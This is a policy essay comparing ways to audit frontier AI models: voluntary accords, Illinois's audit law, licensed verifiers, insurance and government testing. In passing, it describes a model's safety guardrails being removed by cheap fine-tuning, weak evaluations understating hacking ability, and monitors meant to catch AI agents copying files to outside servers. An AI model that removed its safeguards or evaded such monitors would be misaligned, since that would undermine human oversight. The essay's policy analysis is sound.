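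The concern that the check is too light applies to Illinois as well as to voluntary arrangements. Illinois audits will confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In the Washington Examiner, a writer from Fathom describes developers under the state laws as "grading their own homework", though Fathom promotes replacing this arrangement with licensed verifiers.

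The industry has traditionally replied that the methods are too immature for mandatory audits. *Required evaluations*, part of a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, records that the trade group TechNet called mandatory independent AI audits premature. Another group, the Developers Alliance, wanted companies to assess their own risks voluntarily. These groups spoke for companies that would have had to pay for audits, and "premature" is a convenient objection because it can be repeated indefinitely. Illinois sensibly got around it by passing the audit requirement first and delaying the audits themselves.

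Some researchers with less obvious commercial motives also worry about standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that creating auditing standards can do harm, because standards multiply, contradict one another and are ignored while the technology changes. It proposes a permanent board to keep developing and updating them. This is a reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but it doesn't support letting developers set the standards.

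The most careful case for moving gradually comes from *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, but leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. California responds by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The disclosures should then help legislators write better rules.

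One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California agency that receives developers' risk summaries. The report discloses these moves, and its conclusions do not favor the companies. Singer and colleagues think that California must strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, and that its law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

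The evidence dilemma is a strong reason not to fix a safety threshold in law today, but a much weaker reason to let a developer withhold test records or dismiss an auditor after a bad report. Rules against either practice would work equally well whichever tests turned out to be best. Lawmakers could therefore proceed gradually, first guaranteeing auditors access and protecting them from dismissal, then deciding how much risk is acceptable when there is more evidence.

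### A promise without a penalty

The coalition's most serious objection is that voluntary promises carry no consequences. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, argues that a minimal regime needs a defined safety standard, an independent audit against it before release, official power to block a model that fails, and incident reports afterwards. The accord provides a kind of independent audit but none of the rest. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) was less demanding. It advised the G7 to accept AI executives' offer that summer to set standards jointly with governments, provided that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

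Londoño of Cato is more favourable to self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard, while acknowledging that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In August, however, Londoño had criticised an earlier White House framework for testing models, which was also voluntary and had not been published. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño*, the criticism was that the framework seemed to overlook what the regulation was supposed to achieve.

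The accord does better in that respect because its text is public and gives outside auditors a purpose. But it does not set an acceptable level of danger, so Londoño's question from August remains only partly answered.

The other argument for voluntary arrangements is that they are faster. The companies accepted dates for hiring auditors within about ten weeks of signing the accord, whereas Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Leicht would prefer legislation but does not expect it in time, and suggests that the White House simply ask companies to admit evaluators. The companies would probably agree, because OpenAI and Anthropic would not want to risk their planned share offerings by suing, and Meta and xAI would not want to damage their relations with the administration. So a company that ignored the accord might face some consequences in practice.

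But Leicht calls this way of governing objectionable, and it is also unreliable. A company could not know in advance what would prompt a call from the White House, and an assessor with a worrying report could not be sure that the White House would call. A president who liked the company, or was busy with something else, might not pursue the matter.

### One weak test under three regimes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into the computers that control a power grid. Under its safety framework, the developer must run a hacking test before every release and treat the model as dangerous if it completes at least 20 of 40 practice attacks. Staff give the model one attempt at each. It completes four, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards.

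The test is too weak because a real attacker can try again. If the model has a 10% chance of completing each attack on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With ten attempts at each attack, the model would complete about 26 of the 40 on average, well above the danger threshold. In reality, it would fail at some attacks however often it tried, so repetition might help less than this. But attackers can also use better prompts and tools. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, another forum post, points out that these change what a model can effectively do, and that METR concedes in its own guidance how hard it is to set an upper bound.

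The developer also could not safely assume that the model would refuse to help, at least if customers can train it further. The same post cites researchers who removed a commercial model's safety guardrails by training it on ten examples, for less than a dollar.

Would an outside assessor catch the mistake and get it corrected?

| | Auditor under the accord | Illinois compliance auditor | Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
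|---|---|---|---|
| Must ask whether the test was strong enough | Only if the contract covers it | Probably not, unless the framework promised a stronger test | Yes, in order to judge the risk |
| Can see the problem | If the developer shares the records or the model | Yes, if the records show the number of attempts | Yes, from the records or by testing the model |
| Can report it | To the board committee; to the public only if the contract allows | To officials and the public, with redactions in the public copy | Directly to the Under Secretary; the public gets a redacted copy |
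| Can force a change | No | No, though the attorney general can act on a violation | No, though the Secretary can suspend the model in an emergency |

#### Under the accord

The accord's standard is whether a company's controls operate as intended. The developer intended to give the model one attempt at each attack, and did so. A determined auditor could reply that the test was meant to detect dangerous hacking ability and failed to do so. Both readings are reasonable, so the result would depend on the contract and on how hard the auditor was willing to argue.

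An embedded evaluator with access to the model might find the mistake within a few days, since running the same 40 attacks ten times requires no new method. A firm with a narrower contract might only confirm that the test took place. The accord allows both kinds of assessment, which illustrates Desai's complaint about rigour.

If the auditor finds the mistake, it reports to the board committee, which could tell management to withdraw the model. If the committee does nothing, the auditor may have no right to tell anybody else. Desai also warns that a developer may dispute a finding or press the evaluator to narrow the scope. Here, the developer could suggest that "hacking tests" meant only the tests listed in the framework.

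#### In an Illinois audit

The Illinois auditor has stronger rights to information but a narrower question to answer. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules but cannot refuse access outright. The auditor can therefore find out how the staff ran the test.

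The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its framework. The framework required a hacking test before release, and the staff ran one, so the developer passes. If the developer had committed in its framework to drawing out the model's full abilities, the auditor could have found a breach.

The law can also be read more generously. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as making companies show that their risk management processes are "actually operating as intended". On that reading, an auditor might object that a test that misses most of a model's hacking ability is not operating as intended. State officials could encourage this reading, but a developer would probably contest it.

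The auditor might also mention the weak test without calling it a violation. That would be valuable, but the attorney general could not easily punish a company for following its own framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that nobody else can bring a case under the law. The audit is also annual, so a model released in January might be in use for most of a year before an auditor reviewed it.

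An auditor depends on the records that staff keep. If the staff wrote down only "4 out of 40", the auditor could not tell how many attempts the model had. Germer argues that even under the FRONTIER Act, oversight begins too late unless people make records at the time of a decision instead of reconstructing them for the auditor.

#### With a licensed verifier

A licensed verifier has to decide whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which it cannot sensibly do without knowing whether the model can attack a power grid. It is therefore the only one of the three assessors that would have to consider how strong the test is.

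The verifier could still miss the developer's mistake and repeat it, because the plan that the Under Secretary approved might itself allow only one attempt per attack.

Suppose the verifier does get the test right and reports that the model can complete 26 of the 40 attacks, which puts it past the developer's own danger threshold. The verifier might recommend that the company restrict the model's hacking abilities to approved customers. The company could reject the advice without a penalty, and would no doubt deny that the risk was imminent enough for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the model.

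### What a certificate would fix

In this example, certification would help most if the auditor did not know that one attempt was too few. An official could use the same file as an exam question and pass only the candidates who asked how many attempts the model had. A cybersecurity firm with no experience of AI might well fail. Desai makes the related point that specialists in model behaviour may know little about internal controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

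Certification could also help an auditor resist pressure. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, lists what a body overseeing assessors might provide, including regular checks of competence, a public register, peer review, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and published disciplinary decisions. At present, an auditor pressed by a client to drop the power grid finding can appeal only to its reputation and its contract. A certified auditor could also reply that it might lose its certificate for dropping the finding.

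The other defects need different powers:

- **Choice of assessor.** Someone else has to assign the auditor, or at least approve its dismissal. Otherwise the developer can pick the most lenient certified firm, as Gujarat's polluting factories could.
- **Scope.** The law or an official has to specify what the auditor must examine. A certified auditor hired to check only the dates of tests would be right to report that the dates were correct.
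- **Access.** Illinois gives auditors a legal right to the material they need without requiring them to hold a certificate, so lawmakers can provide this power separately.
- **Redaction.** Someone outside the company must be able to read the full report and overrule excessive cuts.
- **The standard.** A public body has to decide what counts as a strong enough test, and keep the answer up to date.
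- **Consequences.** An official needs the power to order a correction or stop the use of a model, including when the danger is serious but not imminent.

Certified auditors are also only as independent as the office that certifies them. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, which would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. If White House staff could influence which verifiers kept their licences, the verifiers might depend less on developers but more on the president.

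The accord's signatories could fix some of these defects without waiting for Congress. They could write contracts that let the auditor set the scope, see the raw test records and publish without a veto, and that forbid the company to dismiss the auditor for an unfavourable finding. A company could also promise to hold back a model until it had answered the auditor's most serious objections in writing, and could make that promise enforceable in California by putting it in its published safety framework. A developer that already intended to take its auditor seriously would give up little by signing such a contract. If a developer refused, its board would have some reason to doubt the value of the audit.

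## What are the objections to licensed private auditors, and what are the alternatives?

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers belong to a family of proposals called regulatory markets. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark give the fullest account of the theory, which they first released in December 2019. Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate.

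### How a market for regulators would work

Hadfield and Clark see two weaknesses in ordinary regulation of AI. Legislators and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical rules quickly enough. If they leave the rules to industry bodies instead, private companies end up making choices about acceptable risk that voters should control. A regulatory market divides the work:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a "reasonably low" number of accidents.
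2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

A private regulator would have more power than a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, which can only recommend changes.

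Suppose the government requires developers' monitoring systems to catch 95% of AI agents' attempts to copy files to outside servers. One private regulator pays ten people to stage such attempts by hand. A rival writes software that stages thousands overnight, at half the price and with less disruption. Developers switch to the rival, which now has money to improve its software. The first firm must innovate or close, and officials get a better testing method without having to invent it.

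This works because officials can check the 95%. In the original version of the theory, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield specify that regulators compete on matters such as price and convenience, but not on how far they achieve public goals. The licence is supposed to hold that constant.

If officials can measure the outcome only roughly, a third regulator could cut its price by staging only the easiest attempts. Like the software company, it would appeal to developers because it is cheap, quick and raises few objections. Officials who can't tell efficiency from leniency would let it keep its licence, and careful regulators would lose clients until they lowered their standards too.

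Credit rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement. American regulators officially recognised a few agencies and let financial institutions rely on their ratings, while the sellers of bonds chose and paid the agencies. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. The inquiry blamed pressure from clients and the pursuit of market share, but also poor computer models.

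The government can also try to reward regulators for being careful. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market in which private regulators compete for AI companies' business. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to the level of scrutiny and regulators would then earn too little to keep improving their methods. It recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught.

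How well this works depends on how often the government finds such misses. Say the reward is $1 million, and thorough testing costs $400,000 more than superficial testing. A regulator that cared only about money would test thoroughly if superficial work had a better than 40% chance of costing it the reward:

$400,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 40%.

A government that rechecked one audit in ten would fall well short of this, unless it added fines or took away licences.

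The theory is hard to apply to catastrophic risk because it relies on measurable outcomes. Hadfield and Clark's examples include fraud and illegal online content, which occur often enough to count. AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to compare private regulators by their clients' records. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, although the theory's main attraction was that they would not need to understand those methods in detail. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

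### Where licensing could go wrong

A public body could stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors by assigning auditors itself. But auditors would then no longer compete for developers' business, and regulatory markets rely on that competition to improve methods. Auditors could still compete for assignments, as builders compete for public contracts, but government would again need technical expertise, this time to identify and reward the better auditors.

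Having only a few clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent, and *Both eyes open* also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the new regulators. A licensing office could refuse to license any firm that a developer owns. Dependence on fees is harder to prevent, but auditors might reduce it by finding more clients. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work in many countries, licensed by each. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would extend verification to businesses that use AI, such as a company that screens job applicants with it. Both approaches would spread an auditor's income more widely, though a team that is good at checking recruitment software may know nothing about biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the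 evaluation field, so they may benefit from a larger market.

The licensing office itself could fall under the influence of developers or politicians. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both "industry and ideological capture", and argue that lawmakers, not verifiers, should decide which risks need regulating. This would stop a verifier from using its licence to pursue a private cause, but it would not stop an administration from favouring friendly verifiers. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to challenge. Government testing has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because politicians would employ the testers.

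A licence could also make people trust a product too much. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding apply only to a defined version, set of uses and operating environment, and that the record list whatever the verifier left out. A favourable finding on a chatbot would then not cover a new version, or the same model with access to a bank's payment system. This is a good rule for officials and business customers who read the record, but other people will mostly hear that the company passed, and developers are unlikely to emphasise the exclusions in their advertising.

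Defenders reply that people already rely on developers' own claims, and that a limited finding from a qualified outsider is an improvement. This is true if the finding replaces those claims, but less so if legislators treat the licence as a reason to do nothing else about the risk.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity from lawsuits might encourage small specialist groups to apply for licences, but it would weaken their incentive to be careful. The main proposal for replacing hired auditors would instead make the checker pay when it is wrong.

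### Letting insurers do the checking

The AI Frontiers essay that objects to developers hiring their own auditors proposes requiring them to buy liability insurance instead. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, has republished the essay. Liability insurance pays victims when a court finds the insured company liable or the company settles. Before selling a policy, an insurer would assess the developer's models and safeguards to set the price.

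Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of causing damage that uses all of it. The insurer's expected loss is

1% × $1 billion = $10 million a year.

If the insurer carelessly estimates the chance at 0.1% and charges $2 million, it will lose an average of $8 million a year. An auditor on a flat fee who made the same mistake would lose nothing until somebody noticed. The insurer also gains from making its client safer. A better monitoring system that halved the risk would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year, so it could offer the developer a $3 million discount for installing one and still gain.

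Insurers sometimes pay for safety measures that benefit everyone. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gets none of that benefit and so may spend too little on fireproofing. A company that insures the whole street gets most of that benefit. Likewise, an insurer that covered several AI developers could profit from research that made all their models safer.

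#### Rare losses and few customers

Insurers normally set prices by studying past claims, but frontier AI has no record of catastrophic claims. Insurance for it also has very few potential customers, which makes an insurer more likely to go bankrupt. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a forum post, illustrates this with flood insurance. An insurer sells policies for £100 each, and each customer has a 10% chance of a flood that would cost the insurer £600. The insurer makes an average of £40 per policy, but if it has no reserves and sells only ten policies, two floods will bankrupt it. If the floods are independent, the chance of two or more is about 26%. With 100 policies, it would take 17 floods to bankrupt the insurer, and the chance of at least that many is only about 2%.

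An insurer of frontier developers might have only five customers, and their losses might not be independent, since criminals could use the same trick against several companies' models. The insurer would need large reserves, which are expensive, or would have to pass much of the risk to other insurers around the world.

Some losses would be larger than any policy. Take a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard that would reduce its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points at a cost of $20 million a year. The safeguard is worth

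0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year

to society, but the insurer that provided $1 billion of cover would save only $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to insist on the safeguard. The developer would owe the remaining $99 billion, but only until its money ran out.

The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem by pooling insurance. The operators of each nuclear site buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the country's reactor operators must contribute to a pool, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. This gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. AI developers could join a similar pool, but even $16 billion would cover only a sixth of the losses in the example. Nuclear plants also have a government regulator with its own inspectors, so their safety record is not evidence of what insurance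 would achieve alone.

#### Insurers need inspectors too

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing information as insurers' most basic problem. Insurers of businesses that use AI can't see which models their clients run or whether the safeguards those clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' security.

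Cyber insurers can scan a client's computers from the internet, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* points out that such a scan does not show what an AI agent has permission to do or who must approve its decisions. Clients also resist opening their records because they fear the insurer will use them to dispute a claim. A law could require access, but insurers would then need staff who understood the records.

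Many of those people would probably come from the same organisations that now assess frontier models. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) predicts that independent verification will make insurance possible by giving insurers evidence they can trust. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, but the point is reasonable. Insurance might therefore change who hires the auditors more than it replaces them. An insurer wants an accurate answer more than a developer does, at least for losses that the policy covers.

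Competition could also corrupt insurers. An insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster will probably look profitable for years and take customers from more careful rivals. Critics of regulation by insurance also accuse insurers of encouraging clients to comply superficially or to hide information that might be used against them in court. Rules on insurers' reserves can limit underpricing, but the officials who enforce them would need their own estimate of the risk.

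Mandatory insurance looks most useful for AI accidents that cost millions or hundreds of millions of dollars, since a policy can cover the whole loss, but it is weaker against the largest catastrophes. It also works only where the law makes developers liable. If a court decided that the criminal who used a model was solely responsible for an attack, the developer's insurer would owe the victims nothing and would have less reason to prevent future attacks.

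### When should the government do the testing?

Stein and colleagues offer a method for dividing the work between public and private bodies. It has three steps:

1. **Judge how critical the audit is.** This depends on the harm, uncertainty, cost and secrecy involved. For critical audits, independence matters more than efficiency.
2. **Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them.** When an audit is less critical, it makes more sense to use whoever can do it cheaply and well.
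3. **Choose an auditor for each part of the job.** The people who design an audit need not be the ones who collect the evidence or judge it.

The published version, also by Stein and colleagues, compares four types of auditor in idealised form:

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Under public scrutiny | Slow to adjust | Can build expertise if the public cares about the risk; has legal powers and security clearances |
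| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Needs to do good work to win the next appointment | Slowed by public tendering | Specialist skills; access may depend on clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the company | Has a reason to be lenient | Flexible | Specialist skills; access may depend on clearance |
| Internal auditor | Serves the company's interests | Immediately available | Knows the product and can see inside the company |

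Besides aircraft and radio devices, Stein and colleagues looked for these patterns in medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They rated nuclear cybersecurity as highly critical, mainly because an attack could be catastrophic and the information is secret. Public officials judge the audits in that field and share the work of collecting evidence with the plants' staff.

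Government was also more involved where a few companies dominated the industry. The Herfindahl index, which adds the squares of companies' percentage market shares, measures this. Nuclear energy scored 1,500, which Stein and colleagues rated as high. If the five largest AI developers had equal shares of a market to themselves, they would score

5 × 20² = 2,000.

The figure would be higher if the same five companies had unequal shares. By this measure, frontier AI resembles industries where governments usually do much of the checking themselves. A public body would also have fewer audits to do because there are so few companies.

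The measurements are rough, however. Stein and colleagues estimated uncertainty partly from the length of technical standards, and public concern from the number of Google News results. They called the criticality of advanced AI "unclear" in 2024, so their method cannot determine who should test frontier models without a separate judgement about how dangerous the models are.

For AI, Stein and colleagues propose dividing the work between private firms and public bodies according to how deeply the tester must look. Private firms could do most "black-box" tests, which use only a model's answers. Public bodies would be involved mainly in "white-box" tests, which also examine the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which give partial access to them.

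One estimate is that the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Its source calls this a first, simplistic estimate, because the size of an industry does not determine how much auditing it needs. If 200 employees cost an average of $250,000 each, including overheads, the total would be $50 million a year before computing costs. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least four times as much a year on evaluation. The United States or the EU could afford a testing agency of this size, but recruiting its staff would be harder than funding it.

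### What governments do now

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate new models before release. The companies had reached earlier versions under President Biden, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release*. The Trump administration's change in position was prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic had declined to release it publicly. American news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was also testing it.

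Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to write a framework for such reviews. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House discussed a draft with companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping particular tests secret can be sensible, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. The case for hiding which models qualify for review, or what happens after a bad result, is less clear.

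The reviews have affected releases. In June, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models became available again. Forlini reports that officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave the government early access to another model. No private assessor could have stopped a release, but a company could hardly have predicted this response from a voluntary testing scheme. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats called the oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

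Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. The government set it up in 2023 as a research body inside a ministry, and it has no legal power to demand access to a model. In late 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published their findings. The developers still decided when to release the models and could have refused access. Like METR, a government body can therefore do good technical work without any power over the companies, but it depends on them to keep granting access.

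### The AI Safety Board bill

Warner has tried to make federal access compulsory. One of his bills, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the government could not withhold approval or force the developer to reduce a risk. Even if the NSA found that a model could disable a hospital network, the developer could still release it after the 21 days.

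In July, Warner proposed a board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology to deal with AI risks. Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines the models the board would cover by their abilities instead of by computing power or revenue. They include any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. This definition would cover a dangerous model that someone had trained cheaply. But a developer might need to test a model thoroughly to find out whether the law applied to it.

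The version Warner took to the Senate floor on 29 September would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls, and developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

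Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, replied to the broader case for self-regulation by asking whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would restrain themselves instead of maximising their value.

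Cruz's concern about concentrated power is serious, given how the government used export controls in June. But it also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because a Commerce official would license the verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. Schatz's argument supports binding rules of some kind but doesn't show that a government board should do the testing.

Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators had also been negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), though Cruz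 said he was still working on a bill with Republican and Democratic colleagues.

A 45-day review before release would give government testers time to find many dangerous abilities, and the board's standards would attach some consequences to a bad result. But the review may never cover models that a developer uses only internally, because the duty starts 45 days before release. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to assess those models.

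### What the government is better and worse at

The government's clearest advantage is access to classified information. A private biologist may not know which steps in making a weapon foreign programmes still fail at, and officials can't tell anyone who lacks a security clearance. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information. A private auditor could not run such tests alone, because much of the information needed to write the questions is classified.

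But if officials use secret information to conclude that a model is safe, outside scientists cannot check their reasoning. The government may also have mixed motives. The NSA both spies on foreign computer networks and defends American ones, so a model that excels at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. An administration that sees AI as a race with China may not want to delay an American model.

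Pay is a disadvantage of government testing. Most American civil service salaries cannot go much above $200,000. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies offer senior researchers. Some specialists will accept less for access to unreleased models and a chance to serve the public, though many will eventually leave for the companies they used to test. Private auditors can pay more, but they also lose staff to developers.

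Government expertise is likely to remain narrow. A few dozen excellent specialists can test models for hacking and weapons capabilities, but they can't read the internal records of every large developer and check that each followed its safety framework. Accountants and security consultants already do similar reviews in other fields.

### Combining them

Stein and colleagues suggest that a public authority keep a pool of private auditors and assign them to developers according to their expertise. Public budgets and industry fees would pay for the system, and public bodies would review the auditors' work. To win more work, auditors would need to satisfy the authority instead of the developer.

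If five developers each paid $4 million a year into a fund, the $20 million could pay for a $2 million audit of each developer and a $1 million recheck of each audit, with $5 million left to develop better tests. The authority might send a team that specialises in deceptive models to a company whose agents work with little supervision, and a biosecurity team to one whose model is unusually good at laboratory planning. CAISI could run the classified tests and tell the auditor whether a model had passed without revealing the questions.

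Who controls the fund matters as much as who pays into it. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together its first members and providing some of the initial money. The Forum could set this up quickly because the large developers already belong to it, but their membership is also why it should not choose the assessors or decide which ones get more money. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate paying for an evaluation from carrying it out. They cite a survey in which respondents rated a mix of verifiers and other mechanisms at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms, though the survey measured opinions rather than results.

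Insurance could support this arrangement. Each developer's insurer would receive the audit report and use it to set the premium, so a bad finding would cost the developer money even if officials did nothing. The insurer would also have a reason to complain about a superficial audit. Because the report would affect their premiums, developers might fight harder over its wording, which is another reason not to let them choose the auditor.

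When several bodies are involved, each may assume another has covered a risk. CAISI might test whether a model can break into a power grid, while the private auditor examines the company's monitoring and the insurer relies on both. All three might miss an internal version of the model that has no monitoring. The authority could reduce this danger by making one auditor responsible for listing every version in use and stating who had tested it. That auditor would need access to the whole company, including models that only the government had permission to test.
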